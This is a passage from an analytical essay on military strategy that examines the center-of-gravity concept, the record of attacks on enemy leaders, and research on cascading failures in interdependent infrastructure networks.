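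The concept is still widely used. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations*, issued in June 2026, devotes an annex to centers of gravity and divides them into moral and physical strengths. Chinese officers are also interested in the concept. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* discusses articles on the subject that the Chinese military's newspaper published between 2023 and October 2025.

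The word "source," which Echevarria could not find in Clausewitz's German, is now standard in US definitions of the center of gravity. He also thought the American definitions had lost all sense of unity or connection. Every enemy has strengths, so a planner who looks for a source of strength will always find one. If planners first had to show that the enemy's parts depend on each other, they might sometimes have to report that there was no center.

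### Warden's many centers

In *The Air Campaign*, Warden described a center of gravity as the point where an enemy is most vulnerable and where an attack has the best chance of being decisive. This definition combines vulnerability with importance, but a target often has only one of them. Frederick the Great's army was his center of gravity because everything depended on it, yet it was very hard to beat. A country may also have many exposed buildings whose loss would hardly matter.

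Once the definition of a center of gravity includes vulnerability, planners can easily start from what their aircraft can hit. In *Stop Looking for the Center of Gravity* (2014), Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies at King's College London, suspected that some planners began with the targets they could attack most effectively and then declared those targets to be the enemy's center of gravity. He cited no case in which a staff had done this.

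Warden went on to treat every ring as a center of gravity, with further centers inside it. Echevarria thought Warden had found so many that the concept became absurd. The number alone is a weak objection, since Clausewitz allowed for several centers. Having several becomes a problem when a planner stops tracing them back to something they have in common.

In the Gulf War, Schwarzkopf identified three centers of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard, and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. His air commander, Horner, had twelve, which were the same as his twelve sets of targets, from the national leadership to railroads and ports. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Purvis, who led a team of Army planners, later admitted that the staff had worried more about what the center was than about what to do with it. Echevarria thought the war's objectives would have led planners to the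 right Iraqi capabilities without any search for centers.

Warden was nonetheless closer to Clausewitz than the official definitions were, because he looked at the enemy as a whole. But he assumed that every system has an organizing center, whereas Clausewitz thought that enemies varied in how unified they were and that this had to be established in each war.

### Strange's four-part scheme

In 1996 the Marine Corps University's foundation published Joseph Strange's *Centers of Gravity and Critical Vulnerabilities*, which aimed to separate ideas that earlier doctrine had conflated. In Strange's scheme, a center of gravity has *critical capabilities*, the things it can do that make it a center. Those capabilities have *critical requirements*, the conditions and resources they need. A requirement that is open to attack is a *critical vulnerability*. Damaging it should weaken the capability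 that depends on it, and in turn the center itself.

Echevarria illustrated the scheme with an armored force, and it also works for Clausewitz's example of 1814:

| Term | Armored force | Blücher in February 1814 |
|---|---|---|
| Center of gravity | The force itself | Blücher, with his army |
| Critical capability | Striking power | Keeping up the attack and drawing the Austrians after him |
| Critical requirement | Supply lines | An army that can recover from a defeat |
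| Critical vulnerability | Poorly defended transport | An army that has just lost and has not yet recovered |

The last column, read from top to bottom, leads to Clausewitz's advice that Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher while the Prussians were still reeling. Blücher most needed time to recover, and that was when Napoleon could most easily deny it to him. The scheme also improves on Warden's definition by giving importance and vulnerability separate lines, so a planner has to explain how the vulnerable thing connects to the important one.

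But the scheme didn't help planners choose the center of gravity on the top line. They had to know already that Blücher was the more aggressive commander and that the Austrians would follow his lead. A staff that chose the larger army would have put Schwarzenberg there, worked carefully down to the weak points in his supplies, and planned against the wrong army.

Echevarria noticed that many planners in practice start with the capabilities that could affect their mission, without first identifying a center of gravity. He thought this was a sensible place to start. Much of what staffs call center of gravity analysis is therefore an analysis of capabilities, and could be called that.

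### What a point on a map leaves out

Planners eventually have to tell a pilot or a general where to go, so they face pressure to treat a center of gravity as a place. Doing so loses part of the idea, as a hypothetical alliance shows.

Suppose country A has 50,000 soldiers, B has 80,000 and C has 120,000. A will fight whatever the others do. B will fight only as long as A does. C will fight as long as it has at least one ally left. If the attacker defeats A, then B gives up, which leaves C alone, so C gives up too. The attacker has removed 250,000 soldiers from the war by beating 50,000. If the attacker instead defeats C, which has the largest army, then A and B fight on with 130,000.

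Now suppose that B's government decides to fight even without A. C then stays in the war too, because it still has B. After beating the same 50,000 soldiers, the attacker faces another 200,000. Since every army is the same size and in the same place as before, a map marking A's headquarters as the center of gravity would look identical in both cases, but it would be correct only in the first.

B's reason for fighting had changed. Clausewitz would have called that reason the interest that held the alliance together. The attack itself might also change it, if B's government watched A fall and concluded that surrender was too dangerous. A planner who had written down the relation ("B fights only as long as A does") would know to watch for such changes, but one who had marked only a location would have no reason to look at B.

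In *Moving Beyond Mechanical Metaphors* (2017), Amos Fox and Thomas Kopsch argued that modern opponents change too readily for the center of gravity to be a useful concept. An organization that senses what is happening to it can reroute supplies, hide what matters and replace what it loses, so its strength lies in its connections and spare capacity and may have no single source. They thought the concept had suited the Napoleonic Wars because rulers often accompanied their armies. A king who saw his army destroyed felt the result immediately and could make peace. They considered Solferino, in 1859, the last battle of this kind.

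This helps explain why one victory could end a war in Clausewitz's lifetime. It is less convincing as an account of what he meant, since his own list includes capitals, alliances and public opinion, none of which depends on a king being on the battlefield. The point about adaptation is stronger, and it counts against Echevarria's reading as much as the official one, because an organization that loses what holds it together may find a replacement.

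### Should planners drop the term?

Freedman wanted to ban the concept, mainly because he thought countries and armies do not have centers of gravity. Planners who use the metaphor look for a vital core whose loss will make everything else unravel, but a society that loses something important may reorganize and possibly become tougher than before. He also thought the concept encouraged officers to assume they must make the enemy collapse, when armed forces are often there to deter, protect or bargain. He had seen no evidence that decades of work on it had improved any military operation. To show how little people agreed on its meaning, he wrote a definition that covered every version he had found. It allowed for one target or several, strengths or vulnerabilities, and effects that were decisive or only possibly so.

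He proposed that planners ask what position they wish to reach. This is a better opening question because planners must settle their aim before they study the enemy's weak points. It doesn't entirely replace the old question, because a commander who knows the position he wants must still choose how to reach it, and some of the options may depend on whether the enemy will hold together.

Others have been almost as harsh. Stephen Melton, in the title of a 2012 essay, called center of gravity analysis the "black hole" of Army doctrine. Echevarria wrote in 2003 that the US military would do better to abandon the concept than to keep misapplying it. By 2012 he also blamed Clausewitz for giving examples but no objective method for finding a center, and for trying to reduce the many forces at work in a war to a single point. He quoted two officers who said that planning teams could argue for days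 over the enemy's center of gravity, and that the strongest personality usually won.

Echevarria's more serious complaint in the same article was that historians had written many case studies of whether commanders applied the concept, but nobody had systematically tested whether it was true. The historians had assumed that an idea in *On War* was probably valid and that the only difficulty was using it properly. Such case studies are also prone to hindsight. Fox and Kopsch make a similar point about Napoleon's "decisive points". They argue that these were weak spots he exploited as they appeared, and that theorists labeled them decisive only after he had won.

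Mitchell made the most recent case for change. He argued that the concept worked when an army was a compact mass that a general could see, and became less useful as weapons gained range and fighting spread to the air, space and computer networks. He would let planners keep Strange's three lower terms and stop requiring them to name a center. His history weakens the idea of the center as a concentration of strength more than it weakens Clausewitz's idea of a connection between parts, which modern communications could strengthen or weaken. Still, his proposal is modest, and it matches what Echevarria saw planners already doing.

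Defenders of the concept say it helps planners decide what to ignore. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired Army general whom Echevarria quotes, said that thinking about a center of gravity quickly shows that attacking some interesting vulnerabilities would waste resources because it would achieve nothing useful. Steven Kornatz, in *The Primacy of COG Planning* (2016), also defended the concept as a practical aid and had little patience for painstaking debates about what Clausewitz meant. *Go Ahead, Forget Center of Gravity…*, a reply to Freedman in War on the Rocks, set a stricter test, under which the analysis is worth doing only if it identifies something that force can act on and that will affect the system as a whole.

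Mitchell's method does not answer Wass de Czege's argument equally well. Strange's lower terms will produce a long list of vulnerabilities, and a planner cannot tell which ones matter without some idea of what connects the enemy's parts. That is a good reason to keep looking for those connections, but it does not justify a manual that assumes the answer will always be a target. Echevarria advised teaching officers when not to look for a center of gravity as well as how to find one.

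## Leadership as the decisive target

Warden wrote that leaders must be the figurative target of every action in strategic war, and sometimes the literal one. He also thought capturing or killing a state's leader had often been decisive. An attacker can put pressure on leaders by removing them, cutting their communications, or inflicting increasing damage until they give in. Each method depends on different facts about the enemy, and succeeding at one may make another impossible.

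### Three routes to the center

To kill a leader, the attacker has to know where he will be when the weapon arrives and have a weapon that can reach him there. For the strike to succeed, his death must also change what the enemy does. This can happen if the successor wants something different, or if nobody can replace the leader and the organization breaks up. If the successor shares the leader's aims and people obey him, the war goes on much as before.

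Cutting communications leaves the leader alive but unable to direct anyone. Warden thought the bombing of 1991 had done this to Iraq's leaders, and that an unpopular regime in this position would also struggle to keep up morale and prevent rebellion. The method works only if subordinates need new orders. An army that has to move its reserves and counterattack needs many, but a garrison told to hold a town can keep doing so without them. The attacker also has to keep every channel closed, including slow ones such as couriers.

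The Iraqi case is weaker evidence for targeting leadership than Warden supposed. Pietrucha (2015) argued in *The Five-Ring Circus* that the coalition never managed to strike the regime or its communications directly, and that ground forces still had to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Rebellions broke out in March 1991, as Warden's reasoning would suggest, but Saddam Hussein kept enough control of his forces to crush them.

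The third route leaves the leaders in place and damages things they value. They will concede only if they care more about what they are losing than about what they are fighting for, believe that the attacks will stop once they give in, and expect to survive the concession. In *Operations Against Enemy Leaders*, a RAND study sponsored by the Air Force, Hosmer (2001) found that leaders whom the United States had tried to kill or overthrow usually went on defying it. Some trusted their bodyguards and hiding places, and some were willing to die for their cause. Others feared that giving in would cost them the support of the people who kept them in power, which could be more dangerous to them than the bombing.

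Hosmer did find that pressure might work in some circumstances. A leader who fears that continued bombing will set off an uprising may accept terms. If he overestimates that danger, the attacker gains more bargaining power than the damage itself would justify.

### Harold, Hitler and Qadhafi

Warden supported his ranking with three historical examples. In the oldest, William the Conqueror targeted King Harold and succeeded when an arrow killed him at Hastings in October 1066. The arrow is doubtful, since in one of the earliest accounts, Norman knights cut Harold down. Harold's death mattered, but William had to beat an army to reach him, and two of Harold's brothers died in the same battle, which left the family without an obvious candidate for the throne. The magnates in London still chose another king, the teenager Edgar the Ætheling, and submitted only after William had marched around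 the city laying waste to the countryside. William then spent about five years putting down revolts. Warden acknowledged that the leader and the army were often one and the same in that period, so the example cannot show which loss decided the war.

He also noted that Germany kept resisting, however ineffectually, until Hitler died. The timing is right, since Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945 and German commanders signed a general surrender a week later. His death removed a leader who refused to surrender, but his armies had already lost by then. Soviet troops were fighting in the middle of Berlin, and Allied armies held most of the country.

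Killing Hitler earlier might have ended the war sooner, though British officers disagreed about this at the time. Hosmer describes how the Special Operations Executive, Britain's wartime sabotage service, began planning an assassination in June 1944. Supporters believed that only Hitler's hold on the German people kept them fighting. Opponents replied that his blunders as a strategist were helping the Allies, and that Germans would later believe he could have saved them, much as many had refused to accept that their army lost the First World War. Nobody can settle the argument now. Hitler left his Alpine residence for the last time on 14 July 1944, but the planners kept working on an attack there for months.

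Muammar Qadhafi, the ruler of Libya, is a more useful example because he survived, so any change in Libyan policy had to come from pressure on him and not from a new leader. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya, including the compound where Qadhafi lived, in response to the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Reagan wanted to avenge that attack, prevent others and compel Qadhafi to change his behavior. Warden wrote that a handful of bombs around Qadhafi drove him to make concessions.

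Hosmer's account supports part of that claim. Bombs exploded within 50 feet of Qadhafi's residence, and for months afterwards he traveled around the country in an armored bus and seemed confused in his speeches. Attacks on Americans rose at first, with one analysis counting 18 in April alone, but later fell. The US State Department linked Libya to 19 terrorist incidents in 1986 and to six in each of the next two years. European governments had meanwhile sent many Libyan diplomats home and restricted the rest, which made it harder for Libya to mount operations regardless of Qadhafi's intentions.

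In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence official. Hosmer thought the bombing was most likely a delayed reprisal for the raid, and noted that it killed more Americans than all of Libya's other terrorist operations combined. The raid would look successful if judged by the number of incidents between 1986 and 1988, but would look like a bad failure if judged by the number of deaths.

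### What happened when states attacked leaders

Hosmer looked at about 24 cases of attacks on leaders, carried out or only planned, from World War II to 2001. He distinguished direct attacks, support for coups and rebellions, and invasions. He found one success among American direct attacks, in 1943, when American forces shot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet. Fidel Castro, Qadhafi, Saddam, Osama bin Laden and Slobodan Milosevic all escaped. Japan fought on for more than two years after Yamamoto's death.

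American-backed coups succeeded only against weakly supported governments, in Iran in 1953 and South Vietnam in 1963. A rebellion brought down another such government, in Guatemala in 1954. Only invasion worked consistently, in Grenada, Panama and Haiti. This fits poorly with Warden's model, because an invading army reaches the center by going through the outer rings he hoped to bypass.

Hosmer's cases are too few and too varied to give a reliable success rate. He chose them for what they could teach, and all three invaded countries were small and weak. Since he wrote, American soldiers have captured Saddam, in December 2003, and killed bin Laden, in 2011. Both operations followed long searches and sent soldiers to the hiding place, so they are weak evidence of what bombing can do. An insurgency in Iraq grew after Saddam's capture, and al-Qaeda replaced bin Laden with his deputy.

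Some attacks strengthened the people they were meant to weaken. Hosmer describes a raid in Mogadishu, Somalia, on 12 July 1993. American helicopters fired 16 missiles into a house where commanders of Mohamed Farah Aideed's militia were meeting clan elders. Estimates of the dead ranged from 20 (American) to 73 (Somali). Aideed was not there. Rivals within his subclan had come close to driving him out of the city several times, but the attack rallied many of them to his side, and he resolved to kill Americans.

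American forces had many more chances to kill enemy leaders during the few weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human Rights Watch (2003) counted 50 American strikes on senior Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, but the strikes killed dozens of civilians. The organization based its report on more than 200 interviews in ten cities, inspections of bomb sites, and hospital records.

Extracts in *II. Conduct of the air war*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explain what went wrong. American intelligence located many of the leaders by intercepting satellite phone calls, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 meters. About half the bombs would land within 13 meters of the aim point, but the caller could be anywhere in an area nearly sixty times as large as that circle. An Iraqi leader who suspected that the Americans were tracking his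 phone could also hand it to someone else.

Other sources of information did not make up for this. On 5 April American aircraft bombed a house in Basra to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general in charge of southern Iraq. Investigators found that the strike killed 17 civilians. British reports announced al-Majid's death, but coalition forces captured him alive in August. On 7 April a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in Baghdad where intelligence had placed Saddam, killing an estimated 18 civilians. An American general admitted that the military did not know who had been inside.

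These failures show how hard it is to find leaders, but not what killing them would have achieved. The Iraqi government fell within three weeks, with its leaders still alive, because an army took Baghdad.

Governments may persist with such strikes partly because they are easy to explain to the public. In a Miami Herald opinion piece on the death of the Mexican cartel leader El Mencho, James Walsh, a scholar of political violence, suggests that targeted killing gives policymakers a way to measure progress when success is otherwise hard to define, because it produces a name and a result.

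### Comparing hits with misses

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders. It covers 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Whether a bullet hits or narrowly misses is largely luck, so countries where an attempt failed show roughly what would have happened elsewhere if the leader had lived, which a list of cases cannot show.

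Countries whose autocrat was assassinated were about 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy than those whose autocrat survived an attempt. The effects on war were less clear. Assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts, and weaker evidence suggested that they shortened large ones. These results contradict the idea that leaders are interchangeable, but they give little support to assassination as a way to win wars. Most of the assassins were individuals or domestic groups, and a country may react differently when a foreign enemy kills its leader.

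Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, applied the same comparison to insurgencies. According to the Belfer Center, he examined 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003 and confirmed 118 attempts to kill or capture a top insurgent leader, of which 46 (39 percent) succeeded. After a successful attempt, compared with a failed one, campaigns were more likely to end quickly, the government was more likely to win, and violence and insurgent attacks were more likely to fall.

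Johnston's comparison is better than a simple count of what followed each leader's death, because a government might go after leaders when it is desperate or already winning, and either would distort the count. But his method assumes that whether an attempt succeeds is mostly luck. A government with good informers may be better at both catching leaders and defeating insurgents, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of capturing leaders.

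Two other studies of armed groups reached conflicting conclusions. Jenna Jordan, in *When Heads Roll* (2009), studied 298 incidents of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004. She found that groups that lost leaders did not collapse more often than groups that kept them, and that large, old and religious groups were the hardest to break. Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), followed 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008. He found that losing a leader made a group more likely to end, and that the effect was strongest in young groups.

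Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as success. Suppose a group loses its leader, carries out half as many attacks for the next three years, and then disbands. Jordan would record a failure, because she looked for groups that became inactive after the loss and stayed inactive for two years. Price would record that the group ended after losing its leader. Johnston would find that attacks had fallen by half. Jordan and Johnston also made different comparisons. Jordan compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not, but states may concentrate on the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which are likely to be the most resilient. Johnston avoided much of this problem by comparing successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones.

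The studies agree more about which groups are vulnerable. A young group often depends on its founder, while an old one has had time to train deputies and establish routines. Similarly, Hosmer reported that some Israeli intelligence officials thought killing the leaders of small groups forced their successors to spend much of their energy hiding.

A group can also become less effective without collapsing. In *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, Wilner (2010) examined the killings of four Taliban leaders and concluded that the killings had weakened the movement's morale and professionalism and lowered its rate of successful attacks. Even if that is right, the damage did not decide the war, since the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

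### Pape's case for denial

The political scientist Robert Pape made the best-known argument against Warden's priorities in *Bombing to Win* (1996). Pape thought that leaders were hard to find, that their deaths seldom changed policy, and that bombing could rarely cut an army off from its commanders long enough to matter. He argued that air power succeeds through *denial*, destroying the enemy's ability to carry out its military strategy until its leaders see that they cannot get what they want by fighting. Johnston described a near consensus, which included Pape and Hosmer, that attacks on leaders do not work in wars between states.

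If a government is fighting to keep a province, for example, it has a reason to endure the bombing of its capital as long as its army can hold the province. Once it expects to lose the province anyway, fighting on would only add to its losses. On this view, bombers should attack the army and its supplies.

Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel, took a similar position. He argued that even dictatorships must spread their means of control widely to function, so attacks on the center are unlikely to paralyze them. He preferred *interdiction*, attacks on the movement of troops and supplies. In his account, American bombing and mining in 1972 stopped about 70 percent of the materiel that North Vietnam needed to sustain its offensive. In 1991 the coalition cut the capacity of the transport network between Baghdad and Kuwait by 90 percent. Most Iraqi troops at the front still had enough supplies because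 they were stationary and had large stockpiles, but they could not move to counterattack.

Warden replied to Pape in the journal *Security Studies*, but his own 1995 article already contained reasons to reject Pape's conclusion. He thought earlier wars were a poor guide because earlier air forces could strike only a few targets at a time, which gave the enemy time to repair damage and strengthen its defenses. He also expected a campaign against the enemy's armed forces to be the longest and bloodiest kind for both sides, so denial may bring heavy losses even if it works.

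Warden expected that an attacker would normally have to strike several of the inner rings, so his theory does not depend on assassination. The poor record of attempts to kill leaders therefore counts against only one of the ways he proposed to defeat an enemy.

Warden and Pape agreed that leaders decide when to concede, but Pape thought the prospect of defeat at the front persuades them, while Warden thought damage at home could do it even with the army still intact. The Gulf War doesn't resolve the disagreement because Iraq suffered both damage at home and defeat at the front. A clear test would need a government that gave in to attacks on its inner rings while its army could still win. Pietrucha thought American air power had never produced the kind of victory Warden described. The closest case may be Serbia, which withdrew from Kosovo in June 1999 after 78 days of NATO bombing that left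 much of its army intact. But Serbia had also lost Russia's diplomatic support and faced talk of a ground invasion, so that case is disputed too.

### Who can order a surrender?

For an enemy to agree to stop fighting, someone on that side must be able to receive the terms, accept them and order the soldiers to stop, and the soldiers must obey. Killing the leaders may leave nobody with the authority to accept. Cutting communications stops the terms from arriving and the order from going out. Warden put leaders and their communications in the same ring, so an attacker who destroys the whole ring also destroys the means of ending the war by agreement, a difficulty called the termination problem.

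In November 1944 the American general Lauris Norstad proposed marking the anniversary of Pearl Harbor with a huge raid on Emperor Hirohito's palace in Tokyo. According to Hosmer, Norstad had consulted experts on Japanese psychology, who thought that even partial damage would undermine the emperor's standing as an invulnerable deity. Norstad worried that the Japanese might take revenge on American prisoners. His superior, General Henry Arnold, rejected the idea as premature.

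Nine months later the Japanese cabinet split over the Allied terms, and Hirohito broke the deadlock by ordering ministers to accept them. His public declarations then won over many officers who might have resisted. Hosmer concluded that the war would probably have lasted longer if a raid had killed Hirohito, because his heir was an 11-year-old boy without the authority to do the same. This is uncertain, since a regent or the army might have acted. But Norstad's experts had correctly identified the emperor's authority as important and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the Allies needed that authority to end the war.

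Warden could answer that a paralyzed enemy does not have to surrender, because if its army cannot act, it doesn't matter whether anyone orders it to stop. This answer works well when the attacker only wants to prevent something, such as an invasion, but poorly when the attacker wants the enemy to do something, such as leave a territory. Instant Thunder had this problem because it was meant to get Iraq out of Kuwait by isolating the only man who could order the army to leave. Without his order, the stranded troops would have had to decide to go home themselves or be driven out.

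Some captured leaders have ended or nearly ended wars because they could still speak to their followers. Hosmer's examples include Emilio Aguinaldo, who led the Philippine resistance to the United States. After American forces captured him in 1901, he called on his followers to lay down their arms, and five of his seven regional commanders surrendered with their troops. Hosmer also cites Abimael Guzmán, the founder of Peru's Shining Path guerrillas, who made a similar appeal from prison after his capture in 1992. The movement then split and declined.

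The third was Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). During his trial in Turkey in 1999, he called on the group to end its armed struggle. His subordinates promised to obey, partly to save him from execution, but the PKK took up arms again in 2004. In February 2025 Öcalan asked it to dissolve, and in May it announced that it would. He still had authority over the group after 26 years in prison, though that authority had not prevented its return to fighting.

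Capturing leaders can also remove the people most willing to negotiate. In October 1956 the French military forced down an aircraft taking Ahmed Ben Bella, a leader of the Algerian independence movement and later Algeria's first president, to a summit in Tunis. The movement was holding secret peace talks with the French government at the time. It had two rival leaderships, one abroad under Ben Bella and a more hard-line one inside Algeria that directed most of the fighting. Hosmer argues that the capture settled the rivalry in favor of the hard-liners, and that Ben Bella became uncompromising in prison.

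### Successors and standing orders

An organization can prepare for the loss of its leader by settling in advance who takes over and by letting subordinates act without instructions. Hosmer's cases show how much the choice of a successor matters. When Ho Chi Minh died in September 1969, during the Vietnam War, the ruling Politburo had already settled the succession and its war policy, and North Vietnam fought on without a pause. On 21 April 1996 a Russian missile killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the Chechen president, while he was talking on a satellite phone. Chechen commanders followed their constitution and accepted his vice president as his successor. In August they recaptured their capital, Grozny, and Russia agreed to withdraw.

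Delegated authority has a different effect. It keeps units fighting while nobody is in charge at the top, but it may also make them harder to stop. The two kinds of preparation give four combinations:

| | Subordinates wait for orders | Subordinates can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear successor** | A short pause, after which the successor can continue the war or end it | Little or no pause, but the successor can still order a halt |
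| **No accepted successor** | The best chance of paralysis, with nobody able to surrender | Scattered fighting that nobody has the authority to stop |

Warden's theory depends on the enemy's forces being unable to act once their leaders are cut off. If an attacker misjudges how much authority subordinates have, those subordinates could keep fighting on their own, and the attacker might at first mistake the leaders' silence for paralysis.

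Recent cases fall mostly in the top row. On 27 September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, for 32 years. The following week it killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor. Hezbollah's units kept firing rockets and fighting Israeli troops in southern Lebanon, and on 29 October the movement named Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, as its leader. A ceasefire began on 27 November, although Nasrallah had insisted that Hezbollah would keep fighting until there was a truce in Gaza. The fighters evidently did not depend on daily orders from him, and the new leadership accepted terms that he had refused. But Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon, killed many other commanders and destroyed much of Hezbollah's arsenal, so Nasrallah's death alone does not explain the ceasefire.

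American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president within days, so the United States then had to deal with a successor from the same government.

Leaders who expect an attack can also change their organization's place in the table beforehand. British prime ministers, for instance, write sealed letters telling the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The threat of decapitation gives every leader a reason to make similar arrangements, which make an enemy harder to paralyze and, if the leader's successors die too, harder to stop.

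## The four outer rings and how damage is meant to spread

Because attackers can rarely reach an enemy's leaders directly, Warden expected them to work mostly through the other four rings. This means hitting one part of the system to affect another, so the plan fails if the damage doesn't spread.

### From each ring to the center

Warden considered electricity and petroleum products the most important organic essentials because large cities cannot function without them. He thought their loss could lead an enemy to make concessions by causing the whole system to collapse, making it physically impossible to fight on, or creating trouble at home that the leaders could not tolerate. He considered power stations and refineries fragile, and thought German industry had seemed tough in World War II only because more than half the bombs missed by well over a thousand yards.

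Warden expected most states to give way under enough pressure on their power supply, unless the stakes in the war were very high. That exception covers many wars, because a government that keeps fighting while it loses its electricity probably thinks the stakes are that high. Warden also admitted that a blackout might have little short-term effect at the front.

The infrastructure ring holds the transport system and most of a state's industry. Warden argued that a state unable to move goods, services and information would drop to a lower "energy level" and resist less. The effect depends on how much the enemy needs to move. In the Korean War, according to Pietrucha, an American division of 15,000 men needed 500 tons of supplies a day, while a Chinese division of 10,000 needed 60, less than a fifth as much per soldier. Bombing left the Chinese and North Korean armies with enough supplies to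 hold their ground, but it limited their attacks. After 1950 they never kept up an offensive for more than nine days.

Warden had less confidence in attacks on the population. He called direct attacks on civilians morally reprehensible and doubted that they would work, because people in a police state may suffer terribly before they turn on their government. He thought indirect pressure was more promising. He argued that North Vietnam had changed American policy by inflicting more military casualties than the American public would accept, but he told planners not to count on such an effect. His example also conflicts with his ranking of the rings, since North Vietnam influenced the American government by fighting American forces, the ring he considered least worth attacking.

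Whether bombing hardens civilians is disputed. Warden saw no evidence that it had stiffened morale in Britain or Germany, though he accepted that morale did not fall far enough in either country to force a surrender. The economic historian Mark Harrison, in a column for VoxEU, argues that it stiffened resistance in both. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which interviewed German civilians after the war, found that bombing had depressed them but that they had mostly kept working. If so, their low morale did little to change their behavior, and under a dictatorship they had few ways to make the government listen.

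### An army with nothing behind it

Warden's boldest claim is that if an attacker deals properly with the rest of the system, the enemy's fielded forces become a "useless appendage" that their own country no longer supports. Riggins traced the idea to 1864, when General Ulysses Grant sent William Sherman deep into the Confederacy to attack the supplies and public support on which its armies relied. Those armies collapsed the following spring, but by then Grant's own troops had been fighting the most important of them for eleven months.

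An army cut off from its country still has its stored supplies and its last orders. Suppose a garrison has enough supplies for 30 days of attacking. If it uses only a fifth as much per day while sitting in its trenches, they will last 150 days, and an attacker who planned to win within a week will see no effect from cutting it off. Soldiers can follow their last orders for even longer. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant whose superiors had told him never to surrender, held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

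Whole armies have behaved similarly. Pietrucha reports that 110,000 Japanese soldiers starved in and around New Guinea after American and Australian forces cut their supply lines, almost twice as many as died in combat there. The survivors surrendered only after Japan did. German garrisons in several French Atlantic ports, which the Allies bypassed in 1944, held out until Germany surrendered in May 1945.

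Warden could fairly cite these cases as support. The stranded troops did little for their side, and the Allies were right to bypass them. But those troops were useless only because the Allies did not need the ground they held. The Iraqi troops in Kuwait occupied the very territory the coalition wanted.

Armies can also fall apart under bombing. Pietrucha quotes the commander of Iraq's Al Nida Armored Division, who started the 2003 war with 13,000 soldiers and had fewer than 1,000 by the time he was in position in Baghdad. Most of his soldiers had deserted, and the division had not fought American ground troops. American aircraft had been bombing the Iraqi army and the roads it used since the first day, so the case supports attacking the outermost ring directly.

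### How one failure leads to another

Warden said little about why damage should spread from one part of a country to the next. He appealed to the second law of thermodynamics, which he took to mean that everything drifts from order toward disorder, and suggested that energy applied in the wrong places would speed up a complex system's decline. Rinaldi (1995), in *Beyond the Industrial Web*, pointed out that this reading holds only for isolated systems. A country takes in fuel, food and materials from outside and can use them to restore order.

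Rinaldi, an Air Force engineer, agreed with Warden that an economy is a system, but complained that planners had never treated it as one. In World War II and again in 1991, they acknowledged that industries depended on each other, then chose targets within each industry separately. He wanted them to study the links, and he began with how much slack each one had. In a *tightly coupled* pair, a disturbance in one part reaches the other almost at once. A gas-fired power station with no storage of its own is tightly coupled to its pipeline. A station with 90 days of coal in its yard is *loosely coupled* to the railroad that supplies it, so a short rail stoppage will not affect the station.

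He illustrated this with an imaginary economy that has only electricity, gas, oil and communications. If the electricity fails, the gas pipeline stops because its compressors are electric, and the gas-fired generators then run out of fuel. This is a feedback loop, in which damage returns to where it started and makes recovery harder. However, the oil-fired generators have about two months of fuel on site, and the control centers can run on backup generators for two or three weeks. Although the parts all depend on one another, the failure would reach them on different days, and engineers could use the delays to make repairs.

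Rinaldi later returned to the subject with James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Penn State World Campus, which uses their scheme to teach people how health care depends on other services, reproduces their definitions of four types of link:

| Type | What connects the two systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
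| Physical | One needs a material the other supplies | A railroad brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railroad with electricity |
| Cyber | One needs information the other carries | A power grid relies on computerized controls |
| Geographic | Both stand in the same place | A bridge carries a power line and a telephone cable |
| Logical | People's decisions connect them | Cheap gasoline leads to crowded roads in summer |

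The last type matters most for Warden's theory. Engineers can trace how a power failure stops a pump, but the link between a blackout and a government's decision to concede counts as logical in this scheme because it depends on human choices. Rinaldi's thesis covered only the connections between targets and did not address how an attack brings about a political result.

Physicists have studied the spread of failure in more abstract networks. If nine villages are connected only to a tenth, losing one village at random leaves a 90 percent chance that the rest can still reach each other, but losing the tenth cuts them all off from one another. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed the same effect on a much larger scale in *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000). They compared networks in which most nodes have a similar number of links with networks in which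 a few hubs have very many. In the hub networks, removing up to 5 percent of the nodes at random hardly changed the average distance between the remaining nodes, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it.

The study supports Warden's belief that well-chosen damage has more effect than random damage, but not his ranking of the rings, because a hub can be in any ring. The networks in the study also could not repair themselves or add links to create new routes.

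In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues examined two networks that depend on each other. Each node in one network needs a partner in the other, as a power station might need a control computer that in turn needs power. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too. This cuts off more nodes, whose partners then fail, until the process either dies out or leaves almost nothing working. Their formula implies that a single randomly wired network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected part until about 75 percent of its nodes have failed. A coupled pair of such networks breaks up suddenly after an initial loss of about 39 percent of the nodes in one of them.

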